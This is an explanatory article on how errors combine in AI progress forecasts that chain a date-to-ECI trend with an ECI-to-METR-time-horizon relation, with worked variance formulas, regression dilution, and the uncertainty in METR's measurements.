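# Error propagation in AI forecasts that chain separately fitted trends

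## What a chained forecast is and what it measures

A chained forecast uses the output of one fitted relation as the input to another, which is fitted to different data. People who study AI progress often build such forecasts because the quantity that interests them most, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, is slow and expensive to measure. They instead forecast something easier to measure, such as a benchmark score (an AI's result on a fixed set of test problems), and convert that forecast into a task length. Each fitted relation in the chain is a link, and the quantity that one link predicts and the next takes as input is the intermediate measure.

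One chain now in use predicts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the calendar date, then the time horizon from the ECI. The ECI is a single capability scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, by convention 50%.

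A rough version of the chain can be worked out by hand. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has an ECI of 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150. That is a gain of about 1.5 points a month, which would bring the index to about 165 in June 2026. For the second link, Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points appeared to go with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The 15-point gain therefore corresponds to about three doublings. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the forecast for June 2026 is about 18 hours. If the first link had given 160 instead of 165, the forecast would have been about 9 hours.

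In real forecasts, each link is fitted to many models, and the two links use different sets. For the trend over time, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used, by default, only models that beat every earlier release, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022. A link from ECI to time horizon can include only models that METR has measured. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, fits one such link using scores read off a chart that Anthropic published. The scores are from Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. Feeding Epoch's trend into the consultant's relation would require assuming that the two indices, and the two groups of models, behave alike.

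Other chains start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to score better, and chip production helps forecasters estimate how much compute there will be. A widely read forecast from the AI Futures Project uses effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. The forecast's original version used time horizons to set the effective compute at which an "Automated Coder" arrives, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite one does.

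### The time horizon

METR gives AI agents a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do the same tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times or, where METR has no reliable human times, usually an expert's estimate. METR then fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original model as

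log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

where p is the probability that the AI completes a task and t is the human time for that task. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at p = 50%. The number a reflects the AI's strength, and b says how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to zero and solving for t gives the 50% time horizon, 2^(a/b).

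If t is measured in minutes, a hypothetical AI with a = 4.11 and b = 0.5 has a time horizon of 2^8.22, or about 300 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.95 | 95% |
| 75 minutes | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2.5 hours | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 10 hours | −0.5 | 38% |
| 20 hours | −1.0 | 27% |

The curve is shallow, so this AI has a time horizon of five hours at 50% but only about 44 minutes at 80%. The ratio between the two is similar for real models. For Claude Opus 4.7, the consultant predicted 18.8 hours at 50% and 2.6 hours at 80%.

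The five hours is how long the tasks take a human, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every five-hour task. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

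The human in the comparison is skilled but new to the code, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee. The five hours apply to tasks like those in the suite, which are tidy and automatically scored. In a note for METR, a researcher who co-wrote its original paper reports time horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision. The researcher also warns against handing an AI every task shorter than its time horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The AI in the table fails more than a quarter of the 75-minute tasks.

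*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared chained forecasts of 80% time horizons, derived from ECI scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as a statement about ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence that the conversion from ECI went wrong, because the company figures describe messier tasks than METR's, so even a perfect forecast of METR's measurement would not have matched them.

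### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI rests on item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty together. It lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, provided that enough other students sat both. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmarks are the exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

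expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, a machine-learning coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

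The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and every other model's score is an estimate. A score of 160 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At five points per doubling, that interval alone corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in time horizon.

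METR's model is also a form of item response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, but it ties a task's difficulty to the time humans take to complete it. The ECI doesn't tie difficulty to any outside measure, so it can combine many unrelated benchmarks, but its numbers are hard to interpret. In the chain from date to time horizon, hours enter only at the second link, from the ECI to time horizon.

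Neither measure is estimated from release dates or compute, so the forecaster fits any relation to them afterwards and chooses the curve. Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models, predicted later ECI scores better than a single line. Progress was roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models.

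### How well a single link fits

A residual is the gap between an observed value and the value a fitted relation predicts. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was above the prediction from Epoch's earlier trend for reasoning models. In a chain from date to ECI to time horizon, that is a positive residual on the first link. Residuals on links to or from the ECI can be large because models with nearly the same ECI can score very differently on a benchmark. In data from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3-mini (at medium effort) and Claude Opus 4.1 (without extended thinking) both have an ECI of 138.6, but on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, o3-mini scored 64% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%.

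R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted relation accounts for. The consultant's relation between Anthropic's index and the logarithm of the 50% time horizon has an R² above 0.99, but how much error that leaves depends on how widely the data spread. If the time horizons in a sample have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, an R² of 0.99 leaves residuals of about 0.25 doublings, an error of about 19%. An R² of 0.90 leaves about 0.8 doublings, a factor of 1.7. If the sample covered half the range with the same residuals of 0.25 doublings, R² would be 0.96, although the predictions would be no worse. A high R² may therefore result as much from a long history, from models that manage seconds of work to models that manage hours, as from a tight relation among recent models.

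R² also describes only the models already in the fit. A forecast is about a new one, and for that the useful quantity is the prediction interval, a range meant to contain a new observation with a stated probability. For a straight line through n models it is

predicted value ± k · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S)

Here s is the typical size of a residual, and k is a multiplier that depends on the chosen probability and on n. x₀ is the new model's input, x̄ is the average input in the data, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the inputs from x̄. The last two terms under the root account for uncertainty about the line's position. The 1 accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line, and it does not shrink as the forecaster collects more models. Without the 1, the formula gives the narrower confidence interval for the line itself.

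Suppose ten models have ECI scores spread evenly from 130 to 148, and the residuals in time horizon are about half a doubling. For a new model at 139, in the middle of the data, the 90% confidence interval for the line extends a factor of 1.2 either way, and the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 2. At 160, twelve points beyond the last model, the factors are 2.2 and 2.7. Charts often show only the confidence interval. Epoch AI, for example, warns that the shaded band on its chart of expected benchmark scores is a confidence interval, and that individual models may fall outside it.

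### Why forecasters chain

The simplest reason to chain forecasts is that few models have a measured time horizon. METR runs each model six times on every task, about a thousand runs in total, then has people check suspicious successes for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says it has too little capacity to cover every notable release. In spring 2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. The METR data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed cover 26 AIs, while the ECI, at one count, covered 147 models through 1,123 evaluations on 39 benchmarks. A model needs only four usable benchmark scores to be included in the ECI. Developers publish many of those scores on release day, so an analyst can estimate a time horizon from the ECI long before METR reports one.

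METR could not have measured some of the predicted values. By May 2026, it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had so few long tasks. The consultant predicted a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the longest task in the suite took 30 hours. METR has since added tasks that should take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

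Another argument for going through the ECI is statistical. A commenter on Epoch's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, prefers the index as a measure of general capability because it draws on more data and more varied data. The commenter also argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely to show a straight line than the logarithm of the time horizon is. A straighter first link would be easier to extend, but the second link adds error that a forecaster could avoid by fitting time horizon to date directly. Whether the advantage outweighs the added error is an empirical question.

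### Where the errors enter

Some error is noise. An AI that runs the same task twice may succeed only once, human times for a task vary from person to person, and a benchmark score depends partly on the agent setup. This noise makes the intermediate measure less precise both when a forecaster fits a link and when they use it.

A second source of error is that the measures change while their names stay the same. Epoch re-estimates every ECI score as new results arrive, and Barry (2026) describes a change to the statistical model in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present a new version of METR's measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rule that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling dates from the ECI's launch, and it may not hold between later versions of the two measures.

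The remaining problem is selection bias in the data. A trend fitted to record-setting models omits every release that didn't set a record, METR prioritizes models that matter for judging the risks of autonomous AI, and developers may publish only the benchmark results that make their models look good. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the effect of noise but not the bias.

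## How errors combine across two fitted relations

Let x be a model's release date in years, z its ECI score, and w the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon, so that adding 1 to w means one doubling. With a straight line for each link, the chain is

z = a₁ + b₁x + e₁

w = a₂ + b₂z + e₂

Here b₁ is the growth of the ECI in points per year and b₂ is the number of doublings that each point adds. The terms e₁ and e₂ are an individual model's residuals. Putting the first equation into the second gives

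w = (a₂ + a₁b₂) + b₁b₂x + b₂e₁ + e₂

Time horizon therefore grows by b₁b₂ doublings a year, and a model's deviation from that trend is b₂e₁ + e₂ doublings. The second link's slope multiplies the first link's residual. If each ECI point adds 0.2 doublings, a model 5 points above the ECI trend should have a time horizon twice as long as the trend predicts for its release date, even if the second link has no error. In a longer chain, each further link's slope multiplies the residual again.

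For a curved link, the error multiplier is the slope at the point of the forecast. When a chain converts a benchmark score into an ECI, this slope is steep near 0% and 100%, where Epoch AI notes that similar scores go with a wide range of ECI values. On WeirdML, one percentage point of score corresponds to about 0.5 ECI points at a score of 50% and about 2.6 at 95%. If each ECI point corresponds to 0.2 doublings in time horizon, an error of one percentage point in a score of 95% becomes an error of about half a doubling.

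### The variance formula

The two residuals sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes cancel. If they are independent, their variances add, so the scatter of individual models around the chained trend has a variance of b₂²s₁² + s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the residuals. This part of the error is the same for a forecast of next month as for one of next year.

The slopes cause an error that does grow. A forecaster has only estimates of b₁ and b₂, which are wrong by some amounts δ₁ and δ₂. After t years, the forecast gain in time horizon is (b₁ + δ₁)(b₂ + δ₂)t doublings, while the true trend has gained b₁b₂t. The difference is

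t × (b₂δ₁ + b₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₂)

The last product is small and the formula below leaves it out. Each slope's error is multiplied by the other link's slope, and both grow in proportion to t. Let q₁ and q₂ be the standard errors of the two slopes (the typical sizes of δ₁ and δ₂), and let r be the correlation between δ₁ and δ₂. The variance of the whole forecast error, in doublings squared, is then

V = b₂²s₁² + s₂² + t² × (b₂²q₁² + b₁²q₂² + 2r·b₁b₂q₁q₂)

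If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% prediction interval extends 1.645 × √V doublings above and below the central forecast. In hours, the ends of the interval are the central forecast multiplied and divided by 2^(1.645 × √V).

### An illustrative forecast

Suppose that the ECI grows 15 points a year, with a standard error of 2 on that slope and residuals of 2 points. Each point adds 0.2 doublings, with a standard error of 0.03 and residuals of 0.5 doublings. Assume that both lines are exactly right about today's level and that all the errors are independent.

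These numbers are illustrative. Those for the first link are close to published estimates, but the errors for the second link are assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that the record ECI score rose 15.5 points a year after April 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18, which implies a standard error of about 1.5. A later Epoch AI fit gives 14 points a year for reasoning models. The example uses a slightly larger standard error because such intervals leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. When Epoch AI compared eight curves, several that bend upward also predicted later scores well, and it concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

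The central forecast is 15 × 0.2 = 3 doublings a year, so the time horizon should be 8 times longer after one year and 64 times longer after two. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, describes slightly faster growth, a doubling about every 3.5 months. The table gives the standard deviation of each error in doublings.

| Source of error | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
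| Residual of date to ECI (2 × 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Residual of ECI to time horizon | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slope of date to ECI (2 × 0.2 per year) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Slope of ECI to time horizon (0.03 × 15 per year) | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All four combined | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| 90% interval, as a factor either way | 2.7 | 4.7 |

The combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so four errors of nearly half a doubling combine to 0.88 doublings, compared with 1.75 if they were simply added. With the residuals alone, the combined standard deviation would be 0.64 doublings and the 90% interval would be a factor of about 2.1 either way. The slope errors widen that factor to 2.7 at one year. For an AI with a time horizon of two hours today, the forecast for a year from now is 16 hours, with an interval from about 6 to 44 hours. For two years from now, it is 128 hours, with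 an interval from about 27 to 606 hours.

Slope errors make up just under half of the forecast variance at one year and 78% at two years. Measuring a single new model better would therefore do little for the two-year forecast. Fitting the trends to more models, or to models spread over a wider range, would help because either makes the slopes more precise.

The interval is symmetric in doublings but skewed upward in hours, so the mean forecast is higher than the median. In the example, the median gain over two years is a factor of 64, and the mean is about 100. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, chose to forecast the median cost of a technology, partly because the mean depends on an estimate of the variance and, when the slope is uncertain, diverges as the forecast reaches further ahead.

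Two of the example's simplifications make its intervals too narrow. The multiplier of 1.645 assumes the forecaster knows how large the errors are. A forecaster who has to estimate them from ten models would use about 1.86, which raises the one-year factor from 2.7 to 3.1. The example also counts t from today, although a fitted line is most certain at the middle of its data. If both data sets are centered a year ago, a forecast for next year extrapolates two years, and its factor is about 4.7 instead of 2.7.

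### When the slope errors are related

With r = 0.5, the formula adds 0.18 to the variance at one year, and the 90% interval widens from a factor of 2.7 to about 3.0. At two years, it widens from a factor of 4.7 to 6.2. With r = −0.5, the one-year factor falls to 2.4.

A change of units on the ECI scale makes the two fitted slopes negatively correlated. If Epoch stretched the scale by 10%, the ECI would appear to grow 10% faster, each point would correspond to about 9% fewer doublings, and the product of the two slopes would stay the same. These changes cancel only if the forecaster fits both links to the same version of the index.

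The errors in the two slopes can be positively correlated if something temporary raised both measures. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may come from a common measurement artefact, so the two trends do not corroborate each other. Such an artefact could arise if developers trained models on problems resembling the tests. For both slopes to be too high, however, it must have inflated time horizons by proportionally more than the ECI. If it inflated both equally, the growth of the ECI would be too high, but the number of doublings per point would be right. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable stress test, though nobody has shown that the true figure is near it.

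### When misses persist

The formula assumes that each model's residual is independent of the next model's. That is true of some residuals, such as one caused by a lucky run on a benchmark. But if a developer finds a better training method, later models will probably use it too, and the whole trend moves up.

Farmer and Lafond built their forecasts on this second picture. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year's cost is last year's cost plus an average change plus a random shock, and every shock stays in the series. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes with a standard deviation of K, the variance of the error is

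K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the average change exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated average change. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. With five yearly changes in the data, the forecast variance is 1.2K² at one year ahead, 10K² at five years and 30K² at ten years. Because K is also an estimate, Farmer and Lafond multiply these variances by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

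If each link in the illustrative chain gains a new residual every year and none of them fades, the variance from residuals is 0.41 after one year and 0.82 after two, and the two-year factor rises from 4.7 to about 5.6. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average than a fixed trend line for the 53 technologies they studied, especially over short periods. They also note that several studies have found intervals built from a model's residuals to be too narrow. Neither finding comes from AI data, but both are reasons to treat 4.7 as the low end.

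### Regression dilution

The second link takes ECI scores, z, as its input. These scores are noisy estimates, and the noise makes the fitted slope too flat because it spreads the points sideways without moving them up or down. This effect is called regression dilution. Noise in the output, w, makes the slope less certain but leaves it right on average.

*Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on medical studies, writes the effect as

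fitted slope = ρ × true slope, with ρ = σ²_true / (σ²_true + σ²_noise)

where σ²_true is the variance of the true inputs across the sample and σ²_noise is the variance of the measurement errors. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, calls ρ the reliability ratio. It is 1 when there is no noise and approaches 0 as the noise swamps the real differences. In Berglund's own example, which relates a blood test for insulin to the body's sensitivity to insulin, the fitted slope was −0.43 and the corrected one −0.57.

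Because ρ depends on the spread of the sample, the same noise can flatten the slope much more in one fit than in another. Suppose the noise in the ECI has a standard deviation of 2 points and the true slope is 0.2 doublings per point. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 0.96 and the fitted slope is 0.192. Among recent frontier models with a standard deviation of 4 points, ρ is 0.8 and the fitted slope is 0.16. A chain that uses the flatter slope would forecast 2.4 doublings for the coming year instead of 3, or a factor of 5.3 instead of 8. Adding more models of the same kind would not help, since the fitted slope would converge to 0.16. The formula is exact for straight lines. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that for a logistic link it is an approximation that works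 when the effect is modest or the noise is small.

Whether this biases a forecast depends on which input the forecaster uses in the second link. Suppose Epoch scores a new model at 154, with the usual noise, and the model is typical of the group in the fit. The flattened line is then the right one to use. Among models that average 150, a score of 154 is more likely to be too high than too low, so the model's true capability is on average a little below 154. The flatter slope already accounts for exactly this average error, and a forecaster who steepened it to correct for noise would predict too long a time horizon.

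A chained forecast uses a point on the ECI trend, such as 165 for next June, instead of one model's measured score. The luck of individual models has averaged out in the trend, so the forecast should use the true slope between ECI and time horizon. A slope flattened by noise in the measured scores gives time horizons that are too short, and the shortfall grows with distance from the data. The flattened slope also gives too short a horizon for a model whose measured score is far above the fitted group. In a group centred on 150, a score of 175 would suggest a lot of luck, but a new frontier model does not come from that group.

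A forecaster who knows the size of the noise can divide the fitted slope by ρ, although this makes the slope less precise. Berglund warns that the correction is valid only if the measurement errors of the two variables are unrelated, and in this chain they may be related. If a developer tunes a model to the kind of coding problems that appear in both the ECI's benchmarks and METR's suite, both measures overstate the model's ability. This shared error steepens the fitted slope and could offset or outweigh the dilution.

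### The assumption inside every chain

The second equation at the start of this section has no term for x, so it assumes that a model's release date gives no further information about its time horizon once its ECI is known. Under this assumption, two models with an ECI of 150 have the same expected time horizon even if one was released in 2025 and the other in 2026. Every chained forecast makes this assumption, which statisticians call conditional independence. Checking how well each link fits does not test it. A test needs models with a known release date, ECI and time horizon.

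Chaining the two fits assumes that a model's release date doesn't help predict its time horizon once its ECI score is known. Noise in the ECI alone is enough to break this assumption. Of two models with the same measured score, the later one probably has the higher true capability, because capabilities were higher in general when it came out. The date therefore helps predict the time horizon, and a chain that ignores it forecasts too little growth, which is a form of regression dilution.

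The date can also have a real effect. Suppose each ECI point adds only 0.15 doublings to the time horizon, and each year adds another 0.75 regardless of the ECI, perhaps because developers train newer models harder on long tasks. If the ECI grows 15 points a year, the time horizon still grows by 15 × 0.15 + 0.75 = 3 doublings a year. The second link has no term for the date, so when a forecaster fits it to models released over several years, nearly all of the date's effect ends up in the slope, which comes out close to 0.2 (omitted-variable bias). The chain correctly forecasts about 3 doublings a year, even though the slope is wrong.

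The mistake shows up when conditions change. If ECI growth slows to 10 points a year, the chain forecasts 2 doublings a year, while the true figure is 2.25. If the forecaster instead fits the second link to models released within a few months of each other, the slope is 0.15, and the chain forecasts 2.25 doublings a year when the true figure is 3. That is annual growth by a factor of 4.8 instead of 8. The second failure is specific to chaining, because it happens when the two links are fitted to different groups of models.

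The assumption would probably have failed for an index in Epoch AI's work on acceleration, which Epoch built from WeirdML results in the same way as its other indices. The index rose along a single straight line, while the ECI and the logarithm of time horizon both sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch suggests that the setting may explain the difference, since WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but the index also had only about a year of earlier data. If a forecaster had used this index as the intermediate measure and fitted a straight link to time horizon before reasoning models existed, the later forecasts would have been too low, and knowing whether a model came from before or after the change would have improved them. The ECI is a safer intermediate measure by this test because it sped up along with time horizon. But two trends matching over time doesn't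 show that models with equal ECI scores have equal time horizons.

### Why two good fits do not guarantee a good chain

Forecasters often support a chain by reporting the R² of each link. If conditional independence holds and all three quantities come from the same models, the R² between x and w is the product of the two links' R² values. Links with R² of 0.92 and 0.75 would then give 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69.

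Without conditional independence, the end-to-end figure can be much lower or much higher. Let r₁ be the correlation between x and z, and r₂ the correlation between z and w, both positive. The correlation between x and w must lie between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The square-root term is the most that the part of x unrelated to z can contribute to predicting w. For the two links above, r₁ is 0.959, r₂ is 0.866, their product is 0.831, and the square-root term is 0.141. The correlation between x and w therefore lies between 0.689 and 0.972, and the end-to-end R² between about 0.475 and 0.945. If the time horizons in the sample have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, the typical error of a forecast from x is 1.8 doublings (a factor of 3.5) at the lowest correlation and 0.6 doublings (a factor of 1.5) at the highest. The two separate fits are not enough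 to determine which of these is closer to the true error.

Weaker links constrain the end-to-end R² even less. Two links with an R² of 0.5 each are compatible with any end-to-end R² from 0 to 1. Very strong links constrain it tightly. Epoch's trend in the record ECI has an R² of 0.965, and the consultant's link from Anthropic's index to time horizon has one above 0.99. If both figures came from the same models and the same index, the end-to-end R² would have to be at least 0.92. That limit doesn't apply here because they come from different models and different versions of the index. For an actual chain, the R² figures of the links are weak evidence, and a check against measured time horizons is better evidence.

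### Why forecasts of dates have long late tails

Many people use these forecasts to estimate a date, such as when the time horizon will reach a month of work. If the threshold is H doublings away and the time horizon grows by g doublings a year, the date is H/g years from now, so an error in g affects the date through division.

In the illustrative chain, g is 3 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.60, which combines the two slope errors, so its 90% interval runs from 2.0 to 4.0. A threshold 64 times longer than today's time horizon is 6 doublings away, so the central forecast is 2 years. The fast end of the interval gives 1.5 years and the slow end gives 3.0. The symmetric interval for g therefore produces a date range that extends half a year before the central forecast and a full year after it. The imbalance grows with wider intervals: the 98% interval for g, from 1.6 to 4.4 doublings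 a year, gives dates from 1.4 to 3.8 years away.

A less certain slope makes the late tail of possible dates very long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling time of around seven months, but with stated confidence only that growth is around 1 to 4 doublings a year. At those rates, 6 doublings would take between 1.5 and 6 years. If a forecaster gives any real probability to growth stopping, the forecast includes a chance that the date never comes, so the average date has no finite value. The median date is still finite if that chance is below one half.

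An error in the level shifts the date by a fixed amount. If METR's tasks make every AI look better than it is by a constant factor, the threshold is further away by a fixed number of doublings, and the date moves later by that number divided by g. An equal error in the opposite direction moves the date earlier by the same amount. METR used this to argue that its date forecasts are fairly robust. Even if all the measured time horizons were ten times too long, correcting them would add 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the seven-month pace. The delay would be 13 months at 3 doublings a year, but more than three years at 1 doubling a year. A slower trend also makes every other error move the date further.

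### When chaining reduces error

Fitting time horizon to date directly does not remove the residual error of the second link. The first substitution in this section shows that a model deviates from the direct trend by b₂e₁ + e₂, the same scatter as in the chain. In the illustrative example, a direct forecast with perfectly known slopes would also have an interval of a factor of 2.1 either way. The direct and chained forecasts differ in how precisely they estimate the slopes, in what the forecaster already knows about the new model, and in whether conditional independence holds.

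If the forecaster uses the same models for both links and for the direct fit, chaining gains little. Under conditional independence, chaining multiplies the part of the direct slope's variance caused by s₂ by the R² of the first link and leaves the rest unchanged. If that R² is 0.965, like Epoch's, the variance falls by less than 4%. The gain would be large only if z often departed from its trend, because those departures give separate information about how w responds to z.

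Research on the costs of technologies shows the same pattern. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared a direct trend in unit cost with a relation between cost and cumulative production, for 51 products ranging from beer to transistors. The second relation corresponds to the second link of a chain that runs from date to production to cost. With the notation used above for the random walk, and s for the standard deviation of the yearly residuals in cost, the variance of its forecast error is

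s² × (τ + (τ²/m) × r_x² / (v_x² + r_x²))

Here r_x is the average yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, which this version assumes is the same in the future as in the past, and v_x is the standard deviation of that growth from year to year. When production grows steadily, v_x is zero and the formula becomes the one for the direct trend. For wind turbines, r_x was 0.36 and v_x was 0.34, so the slope part of the variance was almost halved. Most of the 51 products had much steadier growth. For solar modules, multiplying the two slopes gives an average yearly change of −0.1209 in the logarithm of cost, compared with −0.1213 from the direct trend. In tests on past data, the two methods' errors were highly correlated.

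Lafond and colleagues gave their cost relation the actual future production in those tests, so the results include no error from forecasting production. They point out that a forecast for a given date also needs an assumption about how fast production will grow. For AI, the record ECI has so far followed its trend closely, more like solar modules than wind turbines.

Chaining helps more when there are many more data for the intermediate measure than for the final one, because the error of the first slope can then be much smaller than that of a direct fit. In the illustrative chain, the two slope errors combine to 0.60 doublings a year, so the chain is more precise whenever a direct fit would have a larger standard error. If METR's early range of 1 to 4 doublings a year is read as a 90% interval, the standard error was about 0.9, and a direct forecast one year ahead would have had an interval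 of a factor of 3.6 either way, compared with 2.7 for the chain. METR has since measured many more models, which narrows the gap. The advantage also requires the additional models in the first link to follow the same relation as those with a measured time horizon.

The forecast improves most clearly when the new model already has an ECI score, because the forecaster no longer needs the first link. For a model 15 points beyond the level at which the second link is well established, the remaining errors in the example are 0.5 doublings from the residual and 0.45 from the second slope. Together they give an error factor of about 2.2 instead of 2.7.

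*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities (2025)* found that chains can also do better without this advantage. It compared two direct methods and four chained ones on language-model benchmarks. The most accurate method predicted a general capability score called PC-1 from release date, then predicted the benchmark score from PC-1. A chain through Elo ratings, which come from people's choices between the answers of two models, was nearly as accurate.

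## How uncertain the time-horizon measurements are

The worked example of a chained forecast assumed residuals of half a doubling in the link from ECI to time horizon. Error in METR's measurements alone could produce that much scatter. METR publishes an interval with each time horizon, and until late 2025 these intervals usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. If the error is normally distributed, a 95% interval of that width implies a standard deviation of about 0.51 doublings.

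In 2026 several people reran METR's analysis under different assumptions. The most detailed account is Alexander Barry's note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured time horizon, 12 hours, so its estimate was the most sensitive to each assumption.

### Where the intervals come from

METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI typically attempted each task eight times. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one.

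The intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Within those families it draws tasks the same way, and within the tasks it draws attempts. It then recomputes the weights, refits the AI's success curve and records the time horizon. After many repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded values.

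The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, says in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow these intervals. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, an AI would pass all of its attempts or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. After two or three attempts at a task, another attempt adds little information, while a new task adds a lot. Barry likewise considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of every statistical choice in the note.

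All the AIs are tested on the same tasks, so the errors in their measured time horizons are correlated. If the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, every AI strong enough to attempt them gets too long a time horizon. As Kwa notes, this correlation makes comparisons between AIs somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Shared error may also explain why the consultant's link from Anthropic's index to time horizon has an R² above 0.99 even though each time horizon is uncertain by a factor of two.

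### Too few long tasks

The intervals widened as AIs' time horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower end is a factor of 2.3 below the estimate, and the upper end is a factor of 5.5 above it and more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

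Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks that should take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The upper end of the confidence interval for its time horizon therefore depends heavily on a few tasks it failed. When a bootstrap draw omits most of those, little data remains to pull the fitted success curve below 50%, and the estimated time horizon can be very long.

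Within months the suite could not set an upper limit on the strongest models' capabilities. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, June 2026) reports this result for a test on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly from information that Anthropic supplied, but that judgement doesn't include a number a forecaster could fit a link to.

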